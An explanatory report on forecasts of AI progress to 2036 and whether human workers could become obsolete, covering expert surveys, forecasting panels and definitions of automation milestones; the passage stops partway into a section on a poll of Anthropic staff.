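# Forecasting AI progress over the next decade and whether human workers will become obsolete

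## What is being forecast, and what would "obsolete" mean?

Forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating when AI will reach particular levels of ability, and how likely it is to reach them by a given date. Researchers survey specialists, convene panels of practised forecasters, extrapolate measured trends and build mathematical models of how AI might speed up its own development. An older, related question in economics is whether machines could one day leave people with no work worth paying for.

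How far AI will progress and whether human workers will become obsolete are separate questions, though people often conflate them. A firm may not buy a machine just because it can do a task, and a worker who loses one job may find another. Anyone who wants to know about human workers over the next decade, from December 2026 to the end of 2036, has to check exactly what each forecast predicts.

### Reading a forecast

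A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years instead of naming one. Suppose someone forecasts when a city will open its first driverless bus line, and gives a 10% chance that it opens by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 90% by the end of 2050. Those dates are the forecast's 10th percentile, median (or 50th percentile) and 90th percentile. The forecaster therefore puts an 80% chance on an opening between the end of 2028 and the end of 2050. The last 10% covers everything later, including never. The late date is eighteen years after the median, while the early date is only four years before it, because a project can run only so far ahead of schedule but can be delayed for decades.

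Real AI forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave his own estimate of when coding will be fully automated, with a 10th percentile in mid-2027, a median in mid-2032 and a 90th percentile in 2085. A headline that gave only "2032" would leave out the one-in-ten chance he sees of a wait of sixty years or more.

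For a group, the word "median" is ambiguous because it can also mean the middle answer among the members. Answers can be combined in other ways too. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 AI researchers answered, asked some people for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and others for its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. The organisers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The group's forecast is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

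This report also uses three technical terms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare AI models with each other or with people. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programmer's command line, whereas a simple chatbot answers a question and stops. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It affects cost as well as ability, so a model that does a job well may still be too expensive to use for it.

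### Milestones, from narrow to broad

The narrowest of the common milestones is the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, which concerns programmers at a single company. In the thought experiment that defines it, a leading AI company of today removes all its human coders and lets the AI use 5% of the company's compute. The AI qualifies if the work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The company would then rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, though some of those engineers may still be better than the AI at parts of the work.

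A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must also have what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Using 1% of the company's compute for this, it must match a staff in which every researcher is as good as the best one. A company would then rather rely on the AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The AI Futures Project describes this as making all human researchers obsolete, though only for the work of improving AI software.

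Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) has a wider scope, and must be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system meets this standard if, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to handle any tenth of them on half of the country's AI-relevant compute. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, gave a plainer version in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She described an AI that is better at remote virology than the best virologists, better at remote software engineering than the best engineers, and so on through every field. Because the definition covers only remote work, a TED-AI might be unable to do physical tasks such as changing a tyre.

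The AI Impacts survey defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could exist while nearly everyone was still employed.

Full automation of labour (FAOL) is defined by occupations instead of tasks. It arrives once engineers could build machines that do the work of every occupation to a higher standard, and at a lower cost, than people can. The same survey forecast a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, although the two might be expected to arrive at about the same time, since an occupation consists of tasks.

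### Why "AGI by 2030" can be both true and false

Most public forecasts instead use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. The AI Futures Project describes it as AI that can do almost everything, but has largely replaced the term with narrower milestones. OpenAI has defined it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is a much weaker standard than the "every" in the definition of HLMI.

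An AI system might be able to take over 95% of remote jobs at the end of 2030 while no robot can rewire an old house. In that case, a prediction of AGI by 2030 would be right if "AGI" meant TED-AI and wrong if it meant HLMI.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel she sat on at the DealBook Summit in New York in December 2024. The moderator asked whether AGI, which he defined as AI able to do everything humans can do, was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight of about ten panellists raised a hand. A little later, eight of the ten said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, but they are a very odd combination. When Cotra pressed some of the panellists, they fell back on a weaker definition, under which AGI more or less existed already.

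For people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast, according to a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog Cotra founded with the journalist Kelsey Piper.

People can agree on a definition and still make very different forecasts. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, debated a demanding milestone that Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. This means AI systems that, together with their factories, mines and robots, could keep maintaining and multiplying themselves if every human died. Cotra thought this was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate was fifty. They disagreed about how fast the physical world can change.

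### Five senses of "obsolete"

Calling human workers obsolete means claiming a lasting loss of the need for human work. That need can disappear in at least five senses. The job of a bookkeeper at a small building firm can illustrate the differences. The bookkeeper records invoices, matches bank statements to the ledger, prepares tax returns and calls the site manager when a receipt is missing.

In the capability sense, the bookkeeper is obsolete once machines can do these tasks as well as a skilled person. The machine may still need so much compute, or so much checking by someone who knows bookkeeping, that the firm saves no money by using it. Nor would such capability necessarily have a large effect on the economy. OpenAI built a benchmark called GDPval from realistic job tasks, with the help of hundreds of experts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that the model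 GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on it while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the benchmark, which it thinks has the same faults as most others.

The cost sense adds the requirement that machines do the task more cheaply as well as better. HLMI applies this sense to every task. For the bookkeeper, it might cover only the invoices and the ledger. If no machine can get a receipt from the site manager or settle a dispute with a tax inspector, the firm can do most of the job more cheaply but still employs a bookkeeper, perhaps for fewer hours.

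In the occupation sense, obsolescence means that all the work of an occupation, such as bookkeeping, can be done without people. Telephone operators came close to this. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), the economist Wassily Leontief recalled that handling a million long-distance calls had taken several thousand operators thirty years earlier, then several hundred, and finally a few dozen. Yet by his account, real wages in the United States kept rising over the same decades, so the loss of an occupation need not reduce the value of human labour in general.

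Human workers are obsolete in the market sense when their labour no longer earns enough to live on. A bookkeeper who retrains as a driver or a carer then finds that no employer will pay a wage that covers food and rent. People could still be of some use. If an hour of the bookkeeper's checking saves a firm two dollars, the checking is useful to the firm, but the bookkeeper cannot live on two dollars an hour.

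In the dispensability sense, the building firm would run as well without any human work or decisions, even the owner's, and a rival that kept people in charge could not compete. Workers who are obsolete in this sense are not necessarily obsolete in all the other four. For example, a law that requires a human signature on the accounts could keep a bookkeeper in well-paid work at a firm that had no other use for one.

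Planned Obsolescence proposes measuring how close a sector is to not needing human workers by comparing how much output would be lost without the people and how much would be lost without the machines. In farming, removing the people would cut output by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000, because tractors do not drive themselves to the field and plan the harvest. Removing the machines would probably cut output by well over 90%. Both losses can be this large because people and machines depend on each other.

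The post then defines three thresholds. AI reaches adequacy when it can first keep work going without people, even if poorly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would, which is roughly what the Automated Coder milestone describes for one trade. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. This has already happened in chess, where a human partner can do no better than agree with the computer's every move. Dispensability begins just before supremacy, when removing people would no longer reduce output.

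### Displacement and lasting loss

Most near-term fears about automation concern displacement, in which workers lose their jobs and later find others, perhaps after a few bad years and at lower pay. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, breaks the case for alarm about AI and white-collar work into three premises: that AI will be able to complete the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions within a decade, that employers will prefer it and lay off large numbers of people, and that new jobs will not make up for those lost. The first two premises are enough for displacement. Obsolescence also requires the third, which is the hardest to forecast because it concerns occupations that don't exist yet.

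A falling need for labour can also lead to people working less instead of losing their jobs. Leontief pointed out that the average working week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, while young people stayed longer in school. These changes took millions of working hours out of the labour market, but nobody called it unemployment. The working week nearly stopped shrinking after the war, which was one reason he expected later automation to be harder on workers.

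Leontief (1983) also argued, in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, that workers would lose their place as the most important factor of production, just as farm horses had lost theirs to tractors. This comparison still frames the debate. The blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces a version of the passage in which Leontief applies the prediction to workers who follow specific instructions, a narrower group than today's forecasts consider.

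Leontief had already used the horses in his 1979 article to show that rising output per worker does not prove that workers are safe. If a farm produces the same harvest with fewer and fewer horses, the "productivity" of each horse seems to rise until the farmer sells the last one. But he also insisted that "human beings are not horses", because people can reason and, in a democracy, vote. Economists still dispute whether the comparison holds.

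Leontief worried mainly about labour and its wages, which is the market sense of "obsolete". Cotra's "obsolescence regime" belongs with dispensability because, unlike the comparison with horses, it also covers the people in charge, such as managers, generals and ministers. The description of her blog's opening post, *What we're doing here*, refers to a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions.

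### What AI can do in December 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025 are largely solved. This happened faster than some close observers expected. METR rates models by their time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which they succeed about half the time. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, since overtaken by newer models, had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Each of the 14 would take a person more than eight hours. Running a whole field without people is harder. According to the 2026 Planned Obsolescence post, agents that had to carry on AI research alone would probably get stuck within weeks, though its author was not sure. Physical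 work lags further behind. Manufacturers are making humanoid robots by the thousands or tens of thousands, but Cotra, who expects more of them than most people do, concedes in her debate with Lee that they are not yet very useful.

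## When do AI researchers expect machines to match people at every task?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running attempt to find out. AI Impacts has repeated it since 2016 with almost the same questions. The 2023 wave produced the two dates already mentioned, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. These dates are 69 years apart even though the two events sound nearly the same, and anyone using the survey has to decide how to interpret the gap.

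In an earlier survey in 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled several groups of AI specialists. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by a date between 2040 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom used a weaker definition than the later survey, since a machine only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

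### The waves from 2016 to 2024

For the 2016 survey, AI Impacts and its collaborators wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. They surveyed researchers from the same conferences in summer 2022 and expanded to six publication venues in October 2023. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in October 2025, compares the forecast dates from the three surveys.

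| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | about 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Surveying a wider pool of researchers in 2023 probably didn't cause the shift. About 58% of that year's respondents had published at the two original conferences, and Grace and colleagues found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. Chance doesn't explain the shift either, since a difference that large would appear in about one in ten thousand samples if opinion had not changed.

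Researchers have moved some of their forecasts later between waves. The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 before it moved 48 years earlier. The survey also covers narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or transcribing speech, and researchers gave later dates in the later waves for 15 of the 18 that Grace and colleagues traced back to 2016. Of the four occupations in the survey, researchers moved the automation date later for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, and earlier only for AI researchers.

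A fourth wave followed in 2024, with 1,580 respondents. The title of the results, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that the expected dates kept getting earlier. AI Impacts took a long time to publish them, and the 2023 figures stayed in use in the meantime. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, early 2026), still treated 2047 as the newest median from a large expert survey. Respondents in all four waves answered before AI agents could finish a day's worth of software work, so their dates show what researchers expected before that advance.

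### How three answers become one date

Half of the respondents name years for three given probabilities (the fixed-probabilities framing), and the other half name probabilities for three given periods (the fixed-years framing). Each person therefore supplies three pairs of a year and a probability.

A researcher who gave the median answers in the fixed-probabilities framing in October 2023 would have put the chance of HLMI arriving at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These figures come from the raw data that Tom Adamczewski (2024) set out for AI Impacts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Those three answers don't show what the researcher thinks about any other year. To fill the gaps, the organisers fit a gamma curve, a standard curve that rises from 0% towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, set its exact form.

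A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years comes very close to this researcher's answers. It passes through 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 years and 88% at 50 years. It misses the last answer by two percentage points because two adjustable numbers generally can't match three answers exactly. At the end of 2036, about thirteen years after the survey, the curve is at roughly 33%. The group's forecast for that year uses this figure, although the researcher never stated it.

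The organisers then average all the respondents' curves for each year. Suppose two colleagues' curves are at 80% and 4% at the end of 2036. The average of the three is 39%, so in their combined forecast the milestone is still less likely than not by then.

An average of this kind gives a lot of influence to people who think a milestone is very far off. If four in ten respondents put almost no probability on it this century, the average can reach 50% only when the other six in ten average 83%. Opinion on FAOL is split in much this way. Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 fall into two big clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. When he recomputed the average FAOL curve, it reached 50% in 2110, slightly earlier than the published date, but did not reach 80% until 2843. That last date mostly reflects the effect of a minority's very low probabilities on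 the average, and should not be read as a considered forecast.

In the 2023 results, the average forecast gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027, 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2047, so the chance by the end of 2036 is between 20% and 50%. The chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) does not reach 10% until 2037. Researchers therefore thought it quite possible that machines would be able to do every task by the end of 2036, but rather unlikely that they would be able to do every job.

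### Why are "tasks" and "occupations" decades apart?

A much later date for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is hard to defend, because an occupation consists of tasks. Yet the FAOL date was more than sixty years later than the HLMI date in each of the first three survey waves.

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to two groups and asked one about HLMI and the other about FAOL, so no one necessarily held both beliefs. The HLMI question received 1,714 answers and the FAOL question received 774. Random assignment means the groups should not have differed much in outlook, so something about the questions must have produced the gap.

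The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities has a large effect of its own, but it can't explain this gap. Adamczewski's tables of raw answers show why. These are the middle answers from the 2023 wave, before any curve-fitting or averaging:

| What respondents filled in | HLMI (tasks) | FAOL (occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
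| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

AI Impacts found a gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) whichever way it asked the question. Respondents asked for years put the date at which FAOL has a 50% chance of happening fifty years later than the equivalent date for HLMI. Those asked for probabilities gave FAOL a 2% chance within twenty years, compared with 30% for HLMI. The raw answers involve no averaging, so averaging can't be the main cause of the gap.

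The table also shows that the answers depend on how the question is framed. In the HLMI column, people who named years gave even odds at 20 years, while people who named probabilities gave even odds only at 40. After curve-fitting and averaging, the figures are 17 and 34 years. Framing also affects forecasts for single occupations. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked other researchers when that chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or an earlier year. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The well-known 2047 estimate therefore combines two sets of answers, one with a wait about twice as long as the other.

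The order of the questions may better explain the gap between tasks and occupations. People in the HLMI group went straight to the general question. People in the FAOL group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated when that would happen, before giving a date for all occupations. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may lead people to give a later date than picturing "every task" in the abstract. This is a conjecture, but AI Impacts could test it by asking some people about FAOL without the preliminary questions.

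The two groups may also have understood the questions differently. In the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest from testing the questions that respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Answers about which occupation would be automated last offer some evidence, mostly against this explanation. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49 and the arts, media and sport with 39. Apart from healthcare, few of these are known for manual work. If respondents had mainly been thinking of the limits of robots, more of them would probably have named plumbers and electricians. Researchers also gave even odds that a machine could install the wiring in a new house within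 17 years, well before either general milestone.

Some respondents may also have answered about adoption. Both questions include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", but occupations involve employers, unions and licences, so it is easy to confuse whether a machine could do a job with whether it will have the job. Even people who study forecasts for a living can do this. Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the question's wording. Language models drafted most of their report, and the human researchers directed and checked it. If respondents made the same mistake in the quarter of an hour the survey takes, part of the gap reflects how slowly they expect employers to change.

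The questions also differ in their assumptions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so respondents who feared a great war or a collapse of research might have given later dates for FAOL. But their fear would have to be extraordinary to explain the whole gap. On Adamczewski's recomputed curves, FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, when HLMI is already above 50%. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to think it more than 60% likely that something seriously disrupts science by then.

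Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. The order of the questions and the confusion with adoption seem the most likely causes, but nobody knows how many of the 69 years each explains. Some researchers may also believe that a job involves more than its individual tasks. If so, they would disagree that the two milestones are nearly the same, and the gap would partly reflect their actual views.

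A third set of answers gives some support to the earlier of the two dates. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, these areas would reach human level in a median of 19 more years. That is close to the 24 years that people gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for FAOL. However, the projection is a loose check at best, because reaching human level in one specialty is easier than beating people at everything.

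The HLMI answers have troubles of their own. Different respondents gave even odds that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, which is three years after the date for HLMI. If "every task" includes the hardest work of mathematicians, then the whole was supposed to arrive before one of its parts. (AI met that mathematical milestone in November 2026, twenty-four years ahead of the forecast.)

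### One range instead of two dates

Readers of the survey tend to remember only one of its two incompatible dates. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results and found seven that gave at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it fits how people usually quote the survey, as if researchers had settled on the 2040s.

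He proposes treating the two questions as different wordings of the same one and pooling the answers, with equal weight for tasks and occupations. He also replaces the average of the curves with their median, taking the middle respondent's probability for each year. The resulting curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He would rather people did not quote the 50% year on its own. For a one-sentence summary, he suggests giving 2048 to 2103 as the period in which the experts think machines will most probably become able to do all human work.

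The respondents disagree even more than that range suggests. The middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Earlier charts of the survey included a narrow band around the average curve, which casual readers could mistake for the spread of opinion. The band only shows how precisely the survey measured the average, and it narrowed in 2023 because more people took part, not because they agreed more. Adamczewski proposes drawing the spread of individual answers instead, and this is the part of his proposal he is most confident about.

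He is much less sure about using the median, and rates his confidence that it improves on the average as "very low". The choice matters a lot for forecasts up to 2036. The median always starts below the average, because a minority who give high early probabilities raise the average but barely affect the median. The chance passes 20% in 2031 on the published HLMI curve, but not until 2048 on the pooled median curve. Part of that delay comes from adding the FAOL answers and part from switching to the median, and neither change is based on new evidence about AI.

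Another objection to pooling is that if respondents had different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast for either one. Adamczewski accepts that a purist could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", but he points out that the published figures already mix the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ by a factor of two. An objection to mixing would therefore apply to 2047 as well. His range is probably the fairest short summary of the 2023 wave, as long as its lower end is not read as the earliest possible date.

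Adamczewski also found that when a gamma curve can't match all three of a person's answers, the organisers' method tends to match two and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98%, which cut the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to one in 5,000. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. But when he used more flexible curves that pass through every answer, the group's dates hardly changed, so the curve-fitting is a much smaller weakness than the survey's questions.

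### Who answers, and what do they know?

In 2023, AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published at the six venues in the previous year and found email addresses for 92% of them. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 15% of the researchers at those addresses responded. After a pilot study compared researchers who were offered payment with researchers who were not, AI Impacts offered everyone $50.

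A response rate of 15% is normal for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, while the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. It matters more whether the 85% who did not respond think differently. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views on the dangers of AI had little reason to sign up in unusual numbers. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

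Some groups responded less than others. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part as the average invitee, and those who took part expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than other respondents. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the average rate. AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to how likely people thought a catastrophe was, but this doesn't show whether seniority affects their dates for HLMI. Most of the organisation's checks for bias concern the questions about human extinction, because those attract the most criticism, so they bear only indirectly on the forecasts of 2047 and 2116.

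Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. This is evidence against the suspicion that enthusiasts dominated the survey, but it also means that most respondents were giving dates for something they had not studied closely. They seem not to have realised how much they disagreed. When AI Impacts asked how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot". Yet among those who named a year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away.

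Expertise in building AI is not the same as skill in forecasting it. Grace and colleagues concede that specialists in other fields have often forecast badly, and they take the size of the framing effects as evidence that their own respondents' forecasts are inaccurate. They also note that the average of many poor guesses can be quite good. But averaging helps only when errors point in different directions and cancel out, and in this survey a change of wording moved nearly everyone the same way.

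Technical knowledge still seems to help people forecast AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate probability forecasts, usually on world events, but both groups underestimated progress. If the survey's respondents made the same kind of error, 2047 is more likely to be too late than too early. However, forecasting what AI models will be able to do in the short term is different from predicting when all work will be automated, and no one has yet been able to check a forecast of full automation. Members of panels that answer the same questions repeatedly can at least learn from their mistakes and revise their answers as results come in.

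## What do forecasting panels and AI company staff expect by 2030 and 2040?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) presented the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that can track how the same people change their minds about AI. Every month the institute sends a new round of questions, called a wave, to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

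LEAP's experts are a more mixed group than the machine-learning researchers in the AI Impacts survey. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Another 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public also took part. Most of the public group had been keen participants in earlier studies. The Forecasting Research Institute weights their answers to match the US population, but weighting probably can't correct for their greater interest in forecasting. Open Philanthropy's support for the project is $1,071,000 over two years, according to its grant note, *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*.

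Panelists also explain their answers in writing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the project's white paper (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), analyses 1.7 million words of these explanations. It also attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. A reader who knew which expert to trust would therefore still face about half of the variation.

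### Three scenarios for the end of 2030

In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the state of AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but has not transformed society. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help.

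The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which left about half for the moderate scenario. The institute first announced these figures as the chances that each scenario would happen, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critical forum post that quotes the original announcement.

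The difference matters because one belief can lead to several answers. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of LEAP members to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The average of these shares, weighted by how likely each is, is 26%. But the most likely share is 10%, and a panelist who misread the question would write 20%. The institute scores answers by squared error, which makes 26% the best response, but few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

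Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the white paper, noticed the mismatch. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's post, the blogger titotal then published a full analysis and discussed it with the institute, which corrected both the paper and its launch post. The corrected text says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question's design by saying that it can score the answers in 2030, whereas nobody can score a private opinion about which scenario came true. That is a reasonable aim, but at least one superforecaster on the panel has admitted misreading the question, and nobody can now tell how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

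The choice of scenarios may also have affected the answers. People who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes still had to count their forecast as "slow", and Bouchard argued that this scenario was already ambitious. In late 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, although the Metaculus question set more detailed conditions than the institute's description.

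### What the panel expected in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks that person does. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute asked about AGI in its eighth survey wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

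This kind of AGI would make office workers obsolete in the capability sense for nearly all their tasks, but not necessarily in the cost sense. A system that did a bookkeeper's work at four times the wage would meet the second condition, but the building firm would keep the bookkeeper until the price fell.

Panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it does. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2047.

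The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century that AGI has arrived. Multiplying the answers to the two questions gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may not come from the same person, but they imply that the typical expert puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 somewhat below 20%. The panel might also take a while to agree that AGI had arrived, so the dates could be later than the panelists' own estimates of when it will exist.

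The AGI forecasts give another reason not to treat the earlier 23% as a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the rapid scenario as one where AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. That is more demanding than the panel's definition of AGI, and the deadline is the end of 2030. If experts had thought in 2025 that this scenario had a 23% chance, they would probably not have given AGI, the easier milestone, only about a 20% chance by 2039 when asked less than a year later. Part of the discrepancy may come from comparing an average with medians.

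Panelists expected much faster progress on a narrower measure, METR's time horizon. The institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Both experts and superforecasters therefore expect about twenty years to pass between AI that reliably does a day's programming and AI that beats strong professionals at nearly all office work. If they are right, even an impressive result on software tasks is weak evidence of when most office workers could be replaced.

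The experts may be underestimating the pace. When the wave opened, the best model's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the wave closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### How have their views changed?

Despite its title, the institute's post compares only one forecast from the eighth wave with an earlier one. That forecast is of AI's importance by 2040, not the AGI date. Panelists in the first and eighth waves estimated this importance on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is for one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for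 changes as large as the rise of humans.

In spring 2026 the experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, which would mean it mattered as much as electricity. They gave it a 24% chance of reaching level 9 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10, for a combined 35% chance that it would matter at least as much as agriculture. They also seem to think AI could have an effect of that size before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

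Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average started lower but rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered it by more than one.

In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely an AI catastrophe would be to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 under the slow and rapid scenarios. The experts' median forecast was 1% if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Because each forecast assumes a scenario, the answers don't show whether the panel had come to think rapid progress more likely.

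### What Anthropic's staff expect

Some people inside AI companies expect much faster progress than this. Murphy and colleagues find that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the imminent superintelligence that leaders of AI laboratories warn about. But a company leader speaking in public may also be addressing investors, customers or regulators. An internal poll gives a better idea of what ordinary employees believe.

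*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 1,334 employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with those of 10,980 US adults. Anthropic polled its staff in August 2026, and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed the public the same month. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes the samples. The US adults had volunteered for an online panel, and the researchers weighted their answers by age, sex, race, education, region and income. The staff came from every department, and the researchers did not weight their answers.

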